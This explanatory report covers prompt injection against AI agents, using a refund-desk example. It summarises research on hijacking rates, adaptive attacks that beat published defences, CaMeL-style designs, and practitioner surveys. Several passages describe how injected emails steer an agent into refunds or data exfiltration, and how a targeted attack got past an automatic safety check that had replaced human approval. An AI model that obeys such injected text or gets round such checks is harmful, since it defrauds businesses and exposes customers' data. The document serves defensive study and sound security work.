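1. The fraudster buys something cheap and writes to the support desk. Most of the email is an ordinary complaint. The rest is text aimed at the model, perhaps formatted so that a person wouldn't see it.
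2. The company's software builds a prompt by joining the system prompt, a description of the assistant's tools, the refund policy and the email.
3. The software splits the prompt into tokens and gives them to the model as one list. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the list and repeats the process.
4. The fraudster's text has made a refund request a likely continuation. The model produces one, with an order number and an amount, in the format that the software treats as a command to a tool.
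5. The refund system checks the assistant's credentials, which are valid, and pays.
6. The assistant sends a polite reply, and the log shows one more refund.

No step in this process checks whether the text that led to a refund request came from someone authorized to request it. Markers and training make an unauthorized refund less likely, but every token in the list can still affect the next token the model generates.

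Prompt injection is also hard to filter at support desks because the company wants the assistant to follow some instructions from strangers, such as a genuine customer's request for a refund. A filter that blocked every email containing an instruction would block much of the inbox. A useful filter would have to distinguish requests that the policy allows from text meant to replace the policy.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

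In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a flaw known for nearly 30 years. Many web security specialists assume that prompt injection is a new form of SQL injection.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the values. The database works out what the command does before it fills in values such as a customer's name. If an attacker types a command in place of the name, the database treats it as a name and finds no matching orders.

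A language model has no separate step that fixes its task before it processes the email. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". The content of the email also has to influence the output, or the assistant couldn't answer it. Detecting injections, marking untrusted text and training models to prioritize instructions all add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. The argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, but The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI made a similar concession the same month.

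David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone can trick into misusing its privileges. For example, a fraudster who can't issue refunds might trick an assistant that can. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software. With a language model, David C argues, they can only make the trick less likely to work and reduce the harm when it does, and a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to use something else.

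SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications. Prompt injection has no known complete fix like the one website owners could adopt against SQL injection.

### NIST's agent-hijacking tests

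In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports experiments CAISI ran in AgentDojo. AgentDojo is an open test environment from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each test, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data that contains instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

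The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

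The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the testers had not written them for banking or travel. A fraudster might therefore need to know little about a company's set-up, and keeping the system prompt secret would be weak protection. The 81% figure applies to a model that is now two years old. The jump from 11% is the more lasting result, because a company that tests with published attacks can underestimate the vulnerability of any model in the same way.

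CAISI also compared five malicious tasks, which succeeded 57% of the time on average. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attacks often succeeded in getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, which could enable many other attacks. Large-scale theft of files succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a harmless email. For the support assistant, a single average would similarly combine undue refunds with replies that reveal another customer's address. The company would do better to report the two separately and decide how much of each it can accept.

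### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's restrictions. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated search, reinforcement learning and gradients to create attacks, and ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

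Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Under adaptive attack, the rate rose above 90% for most of them:

- **Marking or repeating text.** One defence marked text by its source, and another repeated the user's task after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
- **Training.** For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
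- **Filters.** Adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
- **Hidden checks.** One defence ran the agent a second time with a different task and compared its actions. It failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% against one who knew how it worked.

These are close to worst-case figures. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, and in the filter tests the attack program had access to the filter's confidence in each decision. A fraudster writing to a support desk sees only the replies. But the human competitors also had limited information, and as a group they succeeded in every scenario, including those where the automated search failed. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz used a closely related technique to defend the chatbot, putting markers around emails. Attacks on it succeeded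 15% of the time, but attackers of this kind would probably have succeeded much more often.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. A support desk may receive many such attacks by email, since copied attack text is free to send. A filter that removes this text leaves less for other controls to handle.

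### Results for models released in 2026

Some developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is one example. The table combines figures from system cards and from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6 and the coding test of Opus 4.8. The comparison of Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and OpenAI's own figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The last two rows are from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

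| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect-injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
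| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect-injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's indirect-injection test | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

Results within a single test can be usefully compared. Prompt injections succeeded against Opus 5 less than half as often as against its predecessor and a tenth as often as against GPT-5.6 Sol. The tracker shows an even wider gap between Google's best model and Nvidia's openly available Nemotron, so a company's choice of supplier considerably affects its exposure. CAISI also found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more vulnerable than leading American ones.

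Comparing results from different tests is much less reliable. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 injection attempts in a coding environment, while single attempts against the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded 7% of the time in coding. The most likely explanation is that the attacks on Opus 4.8 were better. The setting matters too, since Opus 4.6 did far worse when it operated a graphical interface. A buyer who reads that a model "resists 98% of injections" needs to know which attacks, setting and safeguards the test used.

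Some tests have become too easy to separate the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated common robustness tests, and described an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to find new weaknesses. Attacks can also lose their value as tests once they appear in a model's training data, so Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private.

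An attack success rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). PromptArmor, which sells AI security, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark includes successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. It also claims that no other known benchmark has had successes against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker reports that attackers compromised Carbon 2.5% of the time.

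### Why more attempts succeed more often

As in the example of the résumé screener, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, each with probability p, is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an older Gray Swan test at one, ten and 100 attempts, which can be used to check this formula. The last column instead assumes that half the scenarios are impossible to break and that each attempt on the other half succeeds 10% of the time.

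| Attempts | Measured for Opus 4.5 | If all attempts were alike and independent | If only half the scenarios could be broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 32.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 50.0% |

The simple formula is close at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100. The measured figures look more like a mixture of scenarios, with attacks succeeding after a few attempts in some and only after many in others. CAISI's results on five malicious tasks followed the same pattern. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% after 25 attempts, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to nearly 100%.

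The company therefore can't learn much about its own support desk from an average over many scenarios, because the desk is a single scenario and may be one of those that break easily. If each email to it succeeds 10% of the time, a fraudster who sends 20 has an 88% chance of at least one refund. The company can find out how often such attacks would succeed only by testing its own assistant with the tools and refund policy it uses.

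Even a low success rate can also mean many successful attacks if there are enough attempts. In Gray Swan's test, 0.2% of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. At that rate, 10,000 hostile emails would produce 20 successful attacks on average, whether or not the attempts were independent.

### Training and filtering

Developers usually harden an agent by attacking it automatically and training it on the injections that work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment on whether a larger collection of attacks gives better protection. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. They trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither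 had seen.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the tool hijacked the original model | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result for the model trained on them | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence, and the same happened in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They think repetition is part of the reason. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it with new wording, so the agent trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks. The researchers used only 40 tasks, which they picked because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. Even so, a supplier's claim to have tested against thousands of attacks means little unless the supplier also states how many different techniques those attacks used.

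PIPETTE, a training method from the same researchers, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The hardened model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%, so its resistance didn't come from refusing ordinary tasks.

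Filters often interfere more with users' tasks. Under one attack, the PromptGuard filter blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks because the filter had discarded data the agent needed. If a support desk's filter discards a fraudster's email, only the fraudster goes without a reply, but if someone inserts the same text into the refund policy that the assistant consults for every case, the filter could discard the policy and keep the assistant from handling any case.

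### CaMeL: planning before reading

Some researchers have stopped relying on the model to recognise an attack and instead design systems that limit what untrusted text can cause. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced the best-known of these, CaMeL, in 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes another, Microsoft's FIDES, which also tracks where information comes from.

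Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explain how CaMeL works. Applied to the support assistant, the design has four parts:

1. A privileged model receives the company's instructions but never sees the email. It writes a short program: read the email, extract the order number and the reason for the complaint, look up the order, and pay a refund if the policy allows it or pass the case to an employee if not.
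2. A quarantined model reads the email and supplies the order number and the reason. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the company's rules, for example that a refund goes only to the card that paid for the order.

Text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finishes writing the program before the system opens the email. If the program contains no command to export customer records, nothing in the email can cause an export. This is closer to a parameterised query than marking or filtering is, because the system fixes the possible actions before it handles the untrusted text.

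Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's effect on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which they attribute to the benchmark's limited attacks rather than to immunity. The argument for using CaMeL with current models therefore depends more on CaMeL's guarantee about which steps an email can add than on this benchmark.

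### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The privileged model has to plan without seeing the data, so it needs the format of each tool's output in advance. Its program also has to cover every case that needs different treatment. If a customer writes about two orders at once and the program is written for one, it may fail where an ordinary agent would adapt.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes task performance under CaMeL as comparable to that of undefended agents. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues later found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate on 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Ilia Shumailov, a member of the team, also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper, so the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate the drop.

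*SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own system with CaMeL, a rival. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The comparison required adapting CaMeL's published code to the test, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Planning is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because what appears next depends on each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a CaMeL-style design for such agents kept at most 57% of their performance.

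The protection could be less of a burden for a support desk than in these tests, because most refund cases follow a few patterns that a planner can predict. The company could also send every case that doesn't fit to an employee, and estimate the staff time this would take from last year's tickets.

### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL controls which actions are possible, but the email can still influence the choice between them. A customer who falsely reports damage leads the program into its refund branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering and reports that some of it persisted even with extra defences. At a support desk, this is ordinary lying, which employees also sometimes miss. The program should require evidence, such as a photograph or a carrier's damage report, before it issues a refund.

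The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents each ran CaMeL. One retrieved job applicants' details from a database, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The coordinating agent put the retrieved text into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated those instructions as trusted. An injection hidden in the database then caused the messaging agent to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

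Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this weakness by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack in their benchmark succeeded afterwards, but task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average. If a company split the support assistant into one agent that reads emails and another that pays refunds, it could recreate the weakness by having the first describe the case to the second in free text.

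The rules that the interpreter checks also matter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs in which CaMeL blocked every attack with the rules on, but completed far fewer tasks than with them off. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without rules but saw almost no successful attacks, so the outcome depends heavily on which attacks a benchmark contains.

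The whole approach fails when a user tells an agent to read a file and do whatever it says, because the user has given control to the file's author. In one such run without rules, the planning model wrote a program that could call any of its tools as the file instructed. CaMeL's threat model excludes a related case, in which a document directs a payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems all stop at about this point and suggests that this is a limit of the method. An instruction to "give customers what they ask for" would give customers the same control over the support assistant.

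### What a standard can require

ETSI has a general requirement that AI systems withstand attacks, but it sets no pass mark. The experiments show that choosing one would be hard, because a skilled attacker can raise the success rate of attacks from near zero to above 90%. An assessor does not need to attack the model to check limits on what the assistant can do.

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule is stricter than ETSI's, which lets the support assistant keep its power to pay refunds while it reads a stranger's email. Under David C's rule, the assistant could do only what the customer can do on the company's website, such as view their own orders and apply for a refund. Ordinary software or an employee would then decide whether to pay.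 The rule also protects other customers' addresses, because the assistant never loads them.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a way to test such limits. It describes software that checks an agent's permissions outside the model. The researchers evaluated it by assuming that an attacker already controlled the model and inserting the malicious tool call directly. An assessor could do the same with the support assistant by using its credentials to request a refund of €5,000, or a refund for somebody else's order, and checking whether the refund system pays or refuses. The assessor needs no skill in writing injections, and the result doesn't go out of date when somebody discovers a new technique. In interactive use, the software in *Bounded Agents* lowered task completion by 8.6 points.

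Limits on consequences also cap what a fraudster can gain, however many emails they send. Better training might reduce the success rate to a tenth, but a fraudster can make up for that by sending ten times as many emails. A payment system could instead check that the order exists, that the customer has paid for it and that nobody has refunded it, and never return more than the price. The fraudster could then gain at most the price of their own purchases while keeping the goods. NIST could include such limits in its planned overlays for agents.

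David C expects attackers to need several tries, so he advises organisations to watch their logs for failed tool calls, which can reveal an attack in its early stages. He suggests recording the model's full inputs and outputs if necessary. ETSI advises organisations to analyse logs. A standard could go further by requiring someone to review at least the requests that the payment system refused, since genuine customers should cause few refusals.

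### Whether approval becomes routine

Requiring a person to approve each risky action seems to be a strong control, because a fraudster then has to fool an employee as well as the model. The usual objection is that people who approve hundreds of harmless requests stop reading them. This objection is based on general experience with repetitive checking, since none of the experiments described here measured how often that happens with AI agents.

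Product decisions offer indirect evidence that frequent prompts are unpopular. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before it ran commands. According to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), an automatic safety check has replaced those prompts by default since mid-August 2026. An outside firm had tested the check with 72 scenarios, ten times each, and found no successful injections. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. There were too few runs to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that a perfect test score is not enough to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check.

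How carefully the employee can check each request depends largely on how many there are. If 400 refunds a day need approval and the employee has 100 minutes for them, each gets 15 seconds. If the payment system handles small refunds within fixed limits and only 40 larger ones need approval, each gets two and a half minutes, which is long enough to compare the customer's email with the purchase record. The employee should see both in their original form, because an injection that has changed the assistant's decision may also have changed its summary.

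Either arrangement would meet a standard that requires only "human approval". The standard could also require evidence that the approval works. For example, the company could add a few invalid refund requests to the queue each month, without identifying them to the employee, and record how many the employee rejects. If the employee approves most of them, the company should treat the approval step as a formality and lower the payment system's limits.

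## Surveys and interviews with practitioners

In most of the experiments above, the researchers assumed that the attacker could reach part of the training data, obtain the model's weights, or send the model a few hundred queries. Only the people who run AI systems know how often outsiders have such access, and several teams have asked them since 2020. Most of them answered before companies began connecting language models to email and payment systems, so the older results mainly show what organisations worried about at the time.

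### Interviews with 28 organisations in 2020

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports a Microsoft team's interviews with 28 organisations, mostly large ones in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. The team questioned each organisation's developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though in some organisations one person held both roles. They then read out 11 attacks and asked which would harm the organisation most.

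Poisoning got ten votes, model stealing six, model inversion and backdoors four each, membership inference three and evasion two. Nobody chose any of the other five attacks, which included attacks on the supply chain. The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, although each had only one vote. The paper's count of organisations by industry also adds up to 29, so the team may have counted one organisation twice. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to write abusive messages.

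Few of the organisations were doing much about these attacks. Five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who was busy with phishing and ordinary malware, said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Some analysts assumed that programming libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against manipulation, and some customers of machine-learning services expected the provider to protect against it.

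In the detailed results, 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which may count those three as lacking tools. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, told a conference that almost 90% of corporations and government bodies in a recent survey were not equipped to protect their models, but did not give the sample size. This was probably the same survey, since 25 of 28 is 89%.

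Siva Kumar's team asked for a searchable catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and MITRE ATLAS now provides one. They also asked for playbooks for responding to such attacks, and experts were still asking for these playbooks in 2026.

### The 2022 survey

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) received 139 replies to an anonymous questionnaire. They asked participants what they feared and whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Some participants reported evasion and poisoning, but they worried more about conventional problems such as weak access control, botnets and stolen computing resources.

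Participants who called an attack irrelevant often explained that their application or deployment made it infeasible, which is a better reason than never having heard of it. Larger organisations were no more exposed to attacks than small ones. Organisations that had already faced threats or expected to become a target tended to have more defences.

People who knew more about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks, and the survey probably attracted such people. The team recruited partly through online communities, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models against attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined, saying that they knew too little, had never encountered the topic or didn't find it relevant to their field. Practitioners in general are therefore probably less concerned than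 the 139 who answered.

### "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"

When Grosse presented survey results at a research seminar in July 2022, several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The remark led to a position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that they have to get past a whole system, of which the model is only one part. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, Norton and the AI company Robust Intelligence, according to their conference poster.

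"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that found no incident in which an attacker had used adversarial examples or gradients. The paper also examines data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

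The phishing data can't settle the question because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about. An attacker who had computed the best possible changes would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no expert would have examined it.

A third case was Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with ordinary rules. The outer layers block attacks that rely on many attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result. An experiment that gives the attacker direct access to the bottom model omits these defenses.

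The fourth case concerns counting queries, the usual measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied on their own expertise instead of an algorithm. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the winning attack may have taken more working time even though it used fewer queries.

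Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 about adversarial machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning and three gave a cost in money. None counted human effort. The team makes four recommendations:

- Researchers should define the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities for the whole system.
- They should estimate what attacks and defences cost, including people's time, and should value defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge.
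- Companies should help researchers with bug bounties (payments for reported flaws) and by publishing how their systems are built.
- Researchers should release their code, which only half of the papers did, and treat the errors that others find in it as a way to learn.

On the question in the title, whether real attackers compute gradients, their own answer is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Replies to the argument

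A database of reported incidents can't contain attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed. *AI Security Priorities* claims that publicly disclosed attacks are "only a fraction" of the real number, especially where the target is valuable. It doesn't estimate the fraction, but the 2020 interviews make the claim plausible, because most of the security engineers had no way to detect an attack on a model.

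Another defence of the research is that it prepares for the worst. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 versions of a system that detects intrusions in network traffic, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. They concede that real attackers don't have such access, but justify white-box testing with the usual worst-case argument.

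That argument works only if the test includes the strongest attack. elShehaby and Matrawy ran three standard gradient attacks and attribute part of their best model's resistance to gradient masking, a weakness that Athalye and colleagues exposed in 2018. Attacks that don't use gradients might work better than gradient attacks against such a model.

Guessing can also be systematic. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to an input, keeps the one that moves the detector's output furthest in the wrong direction, and repeats the process from there. This is much the same as the paper's gradient attack, except that the changes are random instead of calculated. The lack of recorded gradient attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody searches for inputs that a model misclassifies.

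Generative AI has made attacks on models easier since 2023. A prompt injection can be one English sentence in an email, so attacking the model is now an easy way to attack the support assistant. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, human competitors succeeded where automated search had failed. This supports the claim that attackers don't need gradients, but it weakens the conclusion many companies drew from that claim, that they could leave attacks on models until later.

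### Six attacks compared with practitioners' systems

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) studied which parts of AI systems outsiders can access. Between April and July 2023, they got replies from 271 people who worked directly with models or data, 201 of whom answered every question. About a third worked in companies with fewer than 50 employees, and about half had models in production. They compared the answers with the assumptions in published research on the six most studied attacks.

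| Attack | Usual assumption in the research | What the practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | Fewer than 11% took that share of their data from public sources |
| Backdoors | The same share of data (20 of 32 papers), and access to inputs later | 4.7% gave outsiders access to both |
| Evasion, white-box | Attacker has the model and can choose inputs | 4.1% allowed both |
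| Evasion, black-box | 100 to 1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 4.8% allowed a number in that range |
| Model stealing | 100 to 100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 12.2% allowed a number in that range |
| Membership inference | Attacker can query the model about each record and see the output | 37.3% allowed this, but often for fewer than 100 queries |
| Attribute inference (working out a sensitive property of the training data) | Attacker has the weights | 7.7% made the model public |

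Each of the six attacks was possible on some of the systems, but researchers had usually assumed that attackers had more access than they do in practice. Participants tended either to let outsiders send queries and see the outputs (a third) or to give them no access to the data, inputs, model or outputs (a quarter).

The rows on queries understate how relevant the research is, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows an unlimited number. By the team's figures, about 29% of participants allowed at least 100 queries, 24% allowed more than 1,000, and 17% allowed more than 100,000 or an unlimited number. Reducing the number of queries an attack needs from 100,000 to 100 would therefore expose only another 12% of participants' systems. Reducing it to a few dozen could expose up to 16% more, because that many participants allowed fewer than 100.

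The criticism of poisoning research also applies less now. Assuming that an attacker controls 10% of the training data was unrealistic, but Souly and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor can need far less. In the survey, at least 42% of the participants who said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data had collected some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it beforehand. Almost half of all participants fine-tuned models made by third parties, which may already be poisoned.

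Participants who knew more about AI security gave outsiders no less access than the others did. In the 2022 survey, people who knew more were also more concerned, so concern may not be enough to change how people build systems.

The support assistant is far more open to strangers than the average system in the survey. The survey probably covered few systems like it, because the team didn't send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

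### Industry and academia in 2026

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 industry professionals with students at Carnegie Mellon University who tried two security exercises on poisoning a model, so it doesn't compare companies with the researchers who write threat models. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues published the study in February 2026 but recruited some of the participants at a conference in 2023.

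Professionals who had studied or worked in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning had no clear link with concern. This fits the 2022 result, though 12 people are too few to establish it. The reporting is also unreliable in places. The table links concern to work experience in privacy but not to education in it, while the text has the reverse. The students found the exercises engaging, which is useful for teachers to know but is little evidence of which attacks matter.

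### The field-wide agenda of July 2026

*AI Security Priorities* asked experts what the field should do next, which is a different question from what threatens their own organisations. Researchers from RAND and the security company Irregular interviewed five senior experts, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. A workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society extended the list and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort, and the researchers counted existing work on each project. They then calculated:

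cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | Hub for security resources |
| 2 | Sharing of information and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | Incident-response playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for agents |
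| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models for AI that attacks its own host |
| 6 | Public–private partnerships | Sharing of information and incidents |
| 7 | Protocols for assessment and auditing | Security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for weights | Analysis of effects on society |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard taxonomy |
| 10 | Risk management for agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

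The resource hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness because it takes little effort and few others are working on it, although it scored only 8.75 for importance, compared with 46.89 for the deterrence strategy. Standards would rank eighth if the published list included auditing protocols, which scored higher than standards but are listed only under importance.

Small differences in rank mean very little here. Before averaging, the researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If all 14 participants rated a project, changing one rating from 4 to 5 would raise its average by 6.4 points. Standards scored 32.5 for importance and the tenth-highest score was 35.2, so one such change could have put standards in the top ten.

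Some of the people behind the agenda could also profit from it. Irregular sells red-teaming, evaluation and auditing, and according to the disclosure statement, the proposals on red-teaming, audits, partnerships and standards could expand its market. Its staff helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents and could benefit from the chapter on agents. RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper and told them about these interests. This review is a reasonable safeguard for the text, but it can't remove any influence that the design of the interviews and workshop had on the scores.

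The agenda's advice on standards is more useful than their rank. It recommends that standards specify measurable properties, such as how quickly monitoring detects an attack and how often it raises a false alarm, instead of a duty to "adequately protect" the weights. ETSI's requirement for "proportionate" protection is also hard to measure. The agenda proposes a grid that matches each component of a system with the controls it needs, and a standard for the text that an agent keeps in its working memory, where an attacker can spread an injection over several messages. It also argues that standards bodies should learn about real attacks from governments and large companies, because published research misses many of them.

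### How many organisations follow a standard

*AI Security Priorities* quotes the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity report for 2025, in which 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them, although 66% expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year.

Having a process is a much weaker condition than following a standard. A company could answer yes if a manager fills in a one-page form. The survey could not have included questions about EN 304 223 or ISO/IEC 27090, because neither existed yet. To measure adoption, researchers would have to name the document and ask organisations which requirements they meet and who has checked. For ETSI's standard, they could ask for evidence that is easy to produce, such as the asset inventory or the date the recovery plan was last tested. ISO/IEC 27090 would be harder to survey, since two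 organisations could both claim to follow its advice and have few measures in common.

### What the answers can't show

Participants name threats they have heard of, even in systems they haven't worked with. In the study by Kakkad and colleagues, only one participant had worked with generative adversarial networks, a method of training image generators, but four reported security weaknesses in them. Answers also depend on which threats the researchers list. The organisations interviewed in 2020 voted on a list of 11 attacks that did not include prompt injection. In 2022, Grosse's team added an invented threat to their questionnaire, which can reveal whether participants call an attack relevant just because it sounds technical.

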